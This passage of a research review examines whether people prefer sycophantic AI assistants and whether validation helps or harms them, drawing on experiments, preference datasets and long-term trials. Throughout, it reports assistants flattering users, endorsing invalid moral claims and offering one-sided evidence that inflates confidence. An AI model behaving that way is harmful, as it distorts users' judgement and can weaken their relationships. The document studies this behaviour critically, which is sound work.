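Some people may want someone on their side whatever has happened, while others may not. The same person may also want different things in different situations, such as sympathy after a bereavement and criticism of a business plan. The preferences that a researcher or company finds may also depend on how they ask. A person can choose between two responses, rate one of them, or say in general what they want from an assistant, and the results may differ.

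A developer should respond differently to each source of variation. Lasting differences between people are a reason to give Dana and Ruth different answers to the same message. If most of the variation comes from situations that affect everyone alike, one assistant that recognises the situation could suit nearly everybody. Variation that comes from how users were asked reflects the method more than the users.

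A simple model keeps the sources apart. Let $P_{ijk}$ be the probability that person $i$ picks the validating response in situation $j$ when asked by method $k$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_{ijk}}{1-P_{ijk}} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k + d_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the person's general leaning, $b_j$ is the effect of the situation on everyone, and $c_k$ is the effect of the method. $d_{ij}$ covers reactions specific to one person in one kind of situation. For example, Ruth might want bluntness about her friendships but comfort about her health.

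If each person chooses only once, researchers cannot separate $a_i$ from $d_{ij}$, or either from chance. Ruth's single choice of C might reflect her character, the topic of friendship, or a passing mood.

### One choice each from 500 people

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults try three assistants and then choose the one they would most want to continue talking to. Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with all three assistants, in random order. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format,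 and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C.

Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that 125 people (25.0%) chose one of the other two assistants, neutral or challenging, and 102 (20.4%) chose the other, but it does not show which got more. So at least one person in five preferred to keep talking to an assistant that had just argued with them.

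When explaining their choice, participants who chose the sycophantic assistant were the most likely to say it had understood them best, and were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

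These reasons suggest that people wanted different things from the conversation, and that the majority did not simply mistake agreement for good advice. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may justify the choice rather than explain it. It is also unclear from the reasons whether the difference lies in the people or in the problems they brought. The same person might value being understood just after a breakup and want objectivity about a job offer a month later.

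Ibrahim and colleagues call the preference robust across topics because the shares did not differ significantly between topics. The test's degrees of freedom imply 11 topics, or about 45 people per topic. With groups that small, chance alone would often make the shares for two topics differ by 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed real differences that large.

### What a second choice would add

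Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ would choose the sycophantic assistant each time they repeated the whole procedure. As with the 55 to 45 split between V and B, two very different populations fit the result. Everyone might have a $p_i$ of 0.546, or 54.6% of people might choose that assistant every time and the rest never.

A second choice would tell them apart. If $\bar p$ is the average of $p_i$, the probability that a person makes the same choice twice is

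$$P(\text{same}) = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

In the first population the variance is zero and about 50% of people would repeat their choice, while in the second everyone would. If 70% of people repeated their choice, the variance would be about 0.098, or 40% of the maximum possible with this average.

If people discuss the same problem again, a repeated choice could come from a general leaning or from something about that problem. If they bring a new problem, only the general leaning should carry over. To measure the effect of the method, researchers could then keep the people and problems the same and ask for ratings instead of a choice. They would also need to wait between rounds, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

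### Choices in three preference datasets

Developers already have records of far more choices than any experiment provides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three public datasets to check whether people prefer agreement. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website vote between two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed for studying diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

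The researchers used their grader to score how strongly each response agreed with the user. They then calculated how often the preferred response agreed more strongly than the alternative and how often it agreed less strongly. The margin is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
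| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties, where both responses agreed with the user to the same degree, were the most common outcome in every dataset. In these cases, the user must have chosen on other grounds, such as accuracy or length.

Without the ties, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of the time in HH-RLHF and 58.9% in Chatbot Arena, so the difference between their margins comes entirely from how often the responses differed in agreement. Community Alignment still differs from both, at 52.5%.

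Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. They seem right that the preference is small, though training can amplify even a small bias. The preference was also often for agreement with something true, as the margins for three kinds of claim show.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
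|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row matters most for sycophancy, and the two datasets differ on it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured responses that agreed with invalid moral claims, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured those that did not. These figures are less certain than the overall margins, because each may rest on only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the researchers' minimum for reporting a category. With so few comparisons, Community Alignment's margin of −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero, but Chatbot Arena's +23.4 would probably still be real.

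The effect of stakes also differed between datasets. As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. It stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

People's roles in these settings could explain the pattern. A Chatbot Arena voter has written their own message and may simply choose the response they like. A crowdworker imagining someone else's serious problem may think harder about what that person needs to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may judge responses with values more explicitly in mind. If roles have this effect, Dana might vote for V on her own birthday message and for B on a stranger's.

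But besides the role, the datasets also differ in their participants, their mix of claims and the models that wrote the responses. Visitors who enjoy testing chatbots for free may differ from paid annotators in five countries, and a voter who types an outrageous moral claim as a joke may vote for the model that plays along. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to show the same pairs of responses to the same people, once as the user and once as a judge.

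The audit also compares responses rather than people, so it does not show how much individuals differ. Researchers could measure this in datasets that identify each participant, such as PRISM.

### More agreement than the default

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one stripped of affirming language and one told to find flaws, neither of which is an ordinary assistant. When researchers compare extra sycophancy with an assistant's normal behaviour, the preference for sycophancy mostly disappears.

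Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

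After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers carried out this choice for some participants, so it had real consequences. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% of people wanted to keep their chatbot, and extra sycophancy reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny, but none suggests that users wanted more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

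*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a GPT-5.4 model. The baseline had no special instructions about its manner. The "objective" version put accuracy above agreement, the "soft" one validated users and disagreed gently, and the "hard" one agreed even when the user was wrong. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

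Participants rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It also scored lowest for respect, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these measures. After adjustment, the hard version scored about 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and about 0.12 below it for satisfaction. With around 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but there was little sign of one.

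The baseline's good ratings may be partly due to its own sycophancy, since it agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement. Users may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

An experiment on romantic and other relationship problems found the same pattern. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes how Hall and Hart gave 438 people a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those given the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

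These results suggest that people on average want about as much agreement as assistants already give, and notice when they get much less. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues found people more willing to reuse a sycophantic model after discussing a conflict of their own, since the alternative model did not affirm them.

The average effect could be near zero even if some people enjoy extra sycophancy and others dislike it. Naveed and Fain's data can't show whether people differ in this way, because each person used only one version. Conlon and Schwardmann's data could, because the same people used both chatbots over about seven conversations each. Their regressions adjust for each person's tendency to give high or low ratings, but estimate a single effect of sycophancy for everyone. Letting this effect vary between people would show how much they disagree about sycophancy.

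Their results do show that the situation affects whether people turn to an AI. Participants were more likely to want a chatbot for complex decisions and for those with a correct answer, and less likely to want one for moral decisions. Developers therefore see disproportionately many choices from situations in which people want an AI's help.

### What people say they want

People's answers to general questions about AI differ from their choices and ratings of its responses. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In an earlier study in their series, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people considered emotional and esteem support much more important from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet most people in the last study chose the assistant that supported them.

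PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who asks for an unbiased assistant and then chooses one that agrees with them may therefore sincerely believe they got what they asked for. For the same reason, a user offered "honest" and "supportive" modes in a settings menu might pick "honest" and then rate its answers poorly.

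People express strong feelings both for and against sycophancy in online discussions. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophantic behaviour and 9.5% was negative.

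These percentages are rough, because the researchers counted emotional words. A sarcastic "I love how it thinks I'm a genius" could count as positive. People who post about sycophancy probably also care about it more than most users do, so the even split doesn't show what users in general think.

Many of the commenters who welcomed validation were dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, had low self-esteem, or had few people to support them. Some wrote that it had helped them recognise abuse, and some that it had saved their lives. Among those who objected, a startup founder had tested whether ChatGPT would push back on bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Another user was tired of being praised for every technical question. One person had simply learned to skip the compliments, and about 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic.

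Noshin and colleagues describe some of these as kinds of user, but they could equally be kinds of situation. Many of those who welcomed validation were writing about distress, and many of those who objected were writing about work. The founder might welcome sympathy after a divorce. But people in distress do not always want agreement. One person with anxiety complained that ChatGPT fed the anxiety by giving them statistics about illnesses whenever they asked, and they wanted it to push back.

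Some people seem to object on principle to constant validation. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI companions, one commenter wrote that she appreciated her husband's disagreement and would not want a relationship that always validated her. Her preference may be lasting, but it concerns marriage, and she might still choose V after a bad day.

### Whether traits predict the choice

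No published study appears to have measured reassurance seeking, rejection sensitivity, narcissism or self-esteem and then had people choose between validating and challenging responses from an assistant. Research on these traits would be more useful to developers if the traits predicted which responses people choose, and the case for personalizing validation by psychological need depends on evidence that they do.

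The nearest result comes from three experiments that Kemp, Bui and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking for love and support in digital places*, using scenarios and real output from AI companions. People with an incongruent self-image expressed a stronger intention to use companions that offered validation. Incongruence, a term from Carl Rogers's theory of therapy, is a mismatch between how people see themselves and what they experience or wish to be. In the third experiment, people who tended to hide their emotions but did not have an incongruent self-image were more inclined to use a companion that offered coaching.

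This fits the idea that people who are uneasy about themselves look for validation. But incongruence differs from low self-esteem, and intending to use a product differs from choosing between two answers. Self-verification theory also predicts that some people with a poor self-image will choose criticism, as they did when Giesler and colleagues offered them a choice of personality profiles.

Other research on traits addresses different questions. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* reports on a study of narcissism and problematic use, but someone can overuse an assistant without preferring flattery. *Reflecting the Self*, which concerns older adults' views of care robots, proposes that narcissistic people will be especially satisfied by robots that make them feel recognised. Zaboski and colleagues write that older measures, such as screen time,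 were not designed to capture how people with obsessive-compulsive disorder relate to an AI, so the tools for this research are also incomplete.

In their earlier studies, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophantic AI were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater prior trust in AI. This is some evidence against large differences between people, but it concerns how sycophancy affected them, not which assistant they chose. The studies did not test reassurance seeking, rejection sensitivity, narcissism or self-esteem.

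Users may also receive different amounts of validation before they choose anything. Du and colleagues suggest that the cues people with high self-esteem give an assistant may draw more flattery from it in some contexts. If confident users get more praise, a correlation between self-esteem and thumbs-up ratings could reflect what the assistant wrote rather than what the users wanted. Researchers would have to show everyone the same responses to rule this out.

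Suppose such a study found a correlation of 0.30 between rejection sensitivity and choosing the sycophantic assistant, about as strong as the trait's correlation with depression. If people were split into equal groups of high and low scorers, and 54.6% still chose that assistant overall, about 70% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would choose it. If a developer gave it only to high scorers, about 35% of people would get an assistant they did not choose, compared with 45% if everyone got it.

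A user's own earlier choices might be a better guide. If 70% of people repeated their choice on a second occasion, a single earlier choice would correlate at about 0.40 with the next one, and the average of five at about 0.55. The 70% is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured the real rate.

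## Whether people are better off for getting the validation they choose

When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three assistants, a majority picked the one that took their side. This choice shows what people like at that moment, but not whether getting it makes them better off. Researchers have tested that in experiments ranging from a single conversation to several months of use.

### Four senses of what is good for a user

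Dana's momentary choice is V, the response she picks when she sees all three. Her considered preference is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them over. Suppose her friend's father was in hospital in the week of the birthday. If Dana knew this, she would prefer B, which asks about the friend's week.

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about such desires in 1971, using the example of a drug addict who craves the drug and hates craving it. Dana may dislike how much she needs people to side with her, and wish she wanted the blunt answer in C.

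Dana's welfare is how well her life goes for her. The best reply for her welfare might be a fourth, a short one that suggests she talk to her sister, who knows the friend and has heard about the father. Dana might refuse this advice even with all the facts, because she hates her family knowing her business. People sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them, as many smokers do, so even a considered preference can conflict with welfare.

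B may be best for Imran in all four senses. Ruth picks C and is proud of wanting it, but C may still be bad for her if she takes every criticism as proof that she drives people away.

| Sense | Closest measure in the research | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary choice | Picking an assistant, or rating it straight after a conversation | Anything that happens later |
| Considered preference | Ratings after weeks of use | How the assistant has affected the user's life |
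| Second-order preference | Reports of trying to use a chatbot less and failing | What the user would like to want instead |
| Welfare | Questionnaires on loneliness, depression, mood and social life | Slow changes, and effects that people do not notice |

Researchers have hardly measured second-order preferences. Scales of problematic use, such as the one in Heng and Zhang's survey, include an item about failing to cut down, but it only detects people whose wishes conflict.

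Many experiments also measure beliefs and intentions, such as how right people feel after a quarrel or whether they plan to apologise. These can affect welfare but are not part of it. Apologising would probably improve Dana's life if she owed her friend an apology and the friend accepted it, but it might not otherwise.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) ran three experiments on interpersonal conflict with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel, all of which readers had judged to be the writer's fault. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the readers. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

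In the third experiment, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
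|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Neither the tone nor the label changed the effect on people's judgements, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it.

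Participants also rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic assistant again for similar questions. People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends.

There is a good case that this was a change for the worse in the imagined quarrels, since Reddit readers had agreed that the writer was at fault. The case is weaker for people's own quarrels, because nobody independently judged who was to blame and the critical assistant had instructions to find fault with everyone. A participant whose flatmate had stolen from them would have been right not to apologise. The third experiment shows that an assistant's verdict can influence people, but not how often it led them to the wrong conclusion.

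These experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants in earlier tests often read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from the approval, the criticism or both. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic assistant neither blamed the other person more nor considered that person's perspective less than people who used the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but this result suggests that the criticism caused part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

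People may also prefer the sycophantic replies because they mistake them for impartial ones. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, perhaps because the sycophantic kind rarely said outright that the user was right. When asked about someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship, which a reader could easily take for an impartial assessment.

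Someone who prefers an assistant because they think it is impartial might change their mind on learning that it had been instructed to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues told the live-chat participants about the manipulation after they had rated the assistant. Asking for a second rating at that point would have been an easy way to measure their considered preference.

### Stronger opinions

Sycophantic assistants can also affect political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost, participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, a version that validated their views, or a version that questioned them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal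 healthcare.

Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and certain, whereas validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversations. If the same holds for personal problems, the part of a sycophantic answer that people enjoy may be different from the part that distorts their judgement, and a developer could remove the distortion while keeping most of the enjoyment.

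This is encouraging for a reply like B, but the experiment does not test such a reply directly. The chatbots that "validated" users agreed with their political views, which is endorsement in the stricter sense. People have also often held their views on gun control for years, so agreement alone may change those views less than it would change a new opinion about a friend.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how one-sided information can mislead even someone who reasons well. When a user with a hypothesis $h^*$ asks for relevant evidence, a sycophantic assistant draws its examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the evidence one would expect if the user were right, instead of from what is actually true. A user who assumes the examples are a fair sample will become more confident in $h^*$ without learning anything about whether it is true.

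For example, suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that her friend has stopped caring about her. The assistant picks out three things from her account that fit this idea, such as a cancelled lunch. If Dana considers each twice as likely if the friend has stopped caring, her odds become

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times 2^3 = 12,$$

which is a probability of about 92%. If she knew that the assistant mentioned only things that fitted her suspicion, and could have found three in almost any friendship, she should stay close to 60%.

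The researchers tested the idea by having people use a chatbot while trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average, although individual changes varied widely (standard deviation 22.7). The ordinary model's behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model instructed to give confirming evidence, so this kind of sycophancy can occur without special instructions.

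Greater certainty does not by itself make anyone worse off. Someone may be comfortable with a stronger opinion on gun control and never act on it. Dana's certainty matters more to her welfare because she will use it to decide whether to phone her friend.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues studied what happens when people repeatedly ask a sycophantic assistant for advice. They began with three shorter studies. They reported many results as $d$, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

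In the first study, 228 people valued emotional support ($d = 0.77$) and esteem support ($d = 0.64$) more from someone close than from an AI, but valued information about equally from either. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one felt they got more emotional support ($d = 0.54$) and esteem support ($d = 0.73$), but not significantly more information. The sycophantic assistant therefore gave people more of the kinds of support that participants in the first study preferred to get from someone close.

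In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the assistants and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort ($d = 0.18$). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough ($d = 0.26$). If the worry is minor, this might spare a friend an unnecessary conversation, but it would make Dana less likely to talk to her sister and find out about the hospital.

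In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks and chose from 16 topics. Each topic was something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

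| Outcome | $d$ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

People felt better after talking with the sycophantic assistant and found those conversations more helpful. Over the three weeks, they also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. But their emotional wellbeing was no better or worse than that of people with the neutral or challenging assistant. The result on self-ratings differs from Rathje and colleagues' finding, perhaps because their participants talked about politics or the comparison was different.

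The drop in social satisfaction is the clearest sign of harm to welfare. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic assistant averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants.

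There are several reasons for caution about this result. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, although the researchers had listed it in advance. The group without an assistant did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured it, so the sycophantic assistant might have lowered people's satisfaction, or the neutral one might have raised it. The topics also made validation unusually likely to be harmful, and people often ask assistants for help with problems where a little undeserved agreement does no damage.

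Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because other people no longer seemed much more understanding than the AI. On average, participants with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

This explanation is plausible but not well established. The gap includes how understood people feel by others, so it would be related to social satisfaction even if the AI played no part. For example, someone who has a bad week with friends will feel both less understood by them and less satisfied with their social life. How understood people felt by the AI did not, on its own, explain the drop.

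### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI that also followed people for four weeks, but did not vary how much the chatbot validated them. The researchers assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

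OpenAI's summary of the research reported mixed effects of voice, with better wellbeing among people who used it briefly and worse wellbeing among people who used it for longer each day. A revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

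The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonelier people may have used it more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* quotes Fang's warning against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not.

In an exploratory analysis, people who scored higher on a scale of attachment tendencies were lonelier at the end. Like the correlations for rejection sensitivity, this result does not show whether more validation would have helped or harmed them.

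Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to validation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with users, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own and expressing care for them. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

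The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern that they added to a language model's internal activations to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. They tested five strengths from −1 to +1. An assistant can be warm without endorsing anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about validation, but the repeated ratings show how a preference changes with experience.

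After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the others more engaging. They found both equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that brief ratings, like those developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

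The later ratings are probably closer to a considered preference, because people knew the assistant better by then. People continued to favour the relationship-seeking models, though experience had weakened that preference. But they still did not know whether the conversations were doing them any good.

On average, people were not better off. Relationship-seeking improved their mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which is good evidence against any sizeable average effect over four weeks. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, did not change significantly either.

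The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Those who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once, and found that only those who discussed politics had improved relative to that group. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken up time that people could have used better, without directly harming them. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to talk to the AI only once.

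Some people seemed to want the AI more while liking it less. Participants became sadder about their conversations ending, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI. Those with relationship-seeking models ended up more interested in future AI companionship than those with relationship-avoiding ones. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness rose.

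That figure is hard to interpret, because about 25% of people would fit the description if both changes were random noise. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, there was about one more for every 11. Some of these people might wish they did not want the AI, like Frankfurt's addict, and others might be quite content, but the researchers did not ask them which was true.

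### Companion apps and loneliness

Chatbots can measurably improve people's wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students who had the app, which also helped them maintain positive emotions. The researchers suspect that the app reduced loneliness partly because it encouraged students to do things with or for other people, such as expressing gratitude. If so, the trial is evidence for an assistant that encourages Dana to go back to her friends, but it gives little evidence about whether an assistant that agrees with her would help.

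The benefits can also last for months. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely students in China who used Replika, a companion app designed to recognise users' emotions, were less lonely after one, three and five months. Such students may have fewer people to turn to than most users, so a supportive chatbot could help them more.

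Surveys of people who already use companion apps give a less favourable picture, but their results are only correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time interacting with others. The researchers adjusted for the many people who dropped out, but they could not rule out that something else, such as a divorce, had both cut people off from others and kept them on the app.

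Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed people over time and suggested that lonely people turned to chatbots and then became lonelier. In a similar analysis of social connection, though, more chatbot use did not lead to less connection later. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution.

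Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors. None of these surveys measured how often the chatbot agreed with the user, so even a reliable link between use and loneliness would not show that validation was responsible.

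### What feeling understood is worth

Part of the disagreement over validation is about what welfare is. If welfare is pleasant experience, the better mood after a sycophantic conversation counts fully, even if it is gone by morning. If welfare is getting what one would want on reflection, the mood counts for less when it depends on believing that the assistant is impartial. Some philosophers hold that friendship is good for people in itself. On their view, Dana loses something if she drops a good friend by mistake, even if she feels fine and never learns of the mistake.

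Feeling understood has clear value on the first view and some value on the others. For someone with nobody to talk to, an hour of relief may be the best part of the day. A cold AI can also be unpleasant. At the end of the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues let people say goodbye to their AI. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

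However, most of the known benefits are short-lived. In human relationships, feeling understood is associated with humility and closer ties to others, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such benefits from a sycophantic assistant.

Validation harms an individual mainly when the assistant is wrong about something important. Suppose V gives Dana one better evening but raises the chance that she permanently loses her friend by 5 percentage points. If the friendship is worth 100 such evenings to her, the expected loss is five evenings, so V leaves her worse off. She would be better off if V raised that chance by less than 1 point. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, because Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to make amends, not whether they did.

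Almost all the evidence of harm concerns endorsement, alone or mixed with validation. None of these trials compared a response like V with one like B on a personal problem. The evidence gives developers a reason to be careful about telling Dana that she was right, but it doesn't show that telling her that her hurt makes sense is bad for her.

In Cheng and colleagues' live chat study, the sycophantic assistant approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The comparison assistant was much further from normal use, because it was instructed to find every user's actions unjustified. The neutral assistant in the three-week study also lacked the affirming language of an ordinary one. A developer who made an ordinary assistant slightly less agreeable should therefore expect smaller effects than either study found.

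### Averages and the people behind them

An average effect can hide people who gain or lose much more than others. Cheng and colleagues checked whether demographics, personality or attitudes to AI changed the effects of sycophancy. None of these changed the effects on people's ratings of the AI, but there were two exceptions for their judgements about the conflict. In one of the two experiments with imagined quarrels, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on how much people felt in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. In the other, the replies swayed people more if they considered the adviser objective.

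The second exception is hard to interpret because participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply. Being persuaded by the reply might have made the adviser seem more objective.

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that agreeableness, the strength of people's social networks and prior trust in AI advice did not change any of the primary outcomes. Social satisfaction was not a primary outcome, so its decline may still have varied from person to person.

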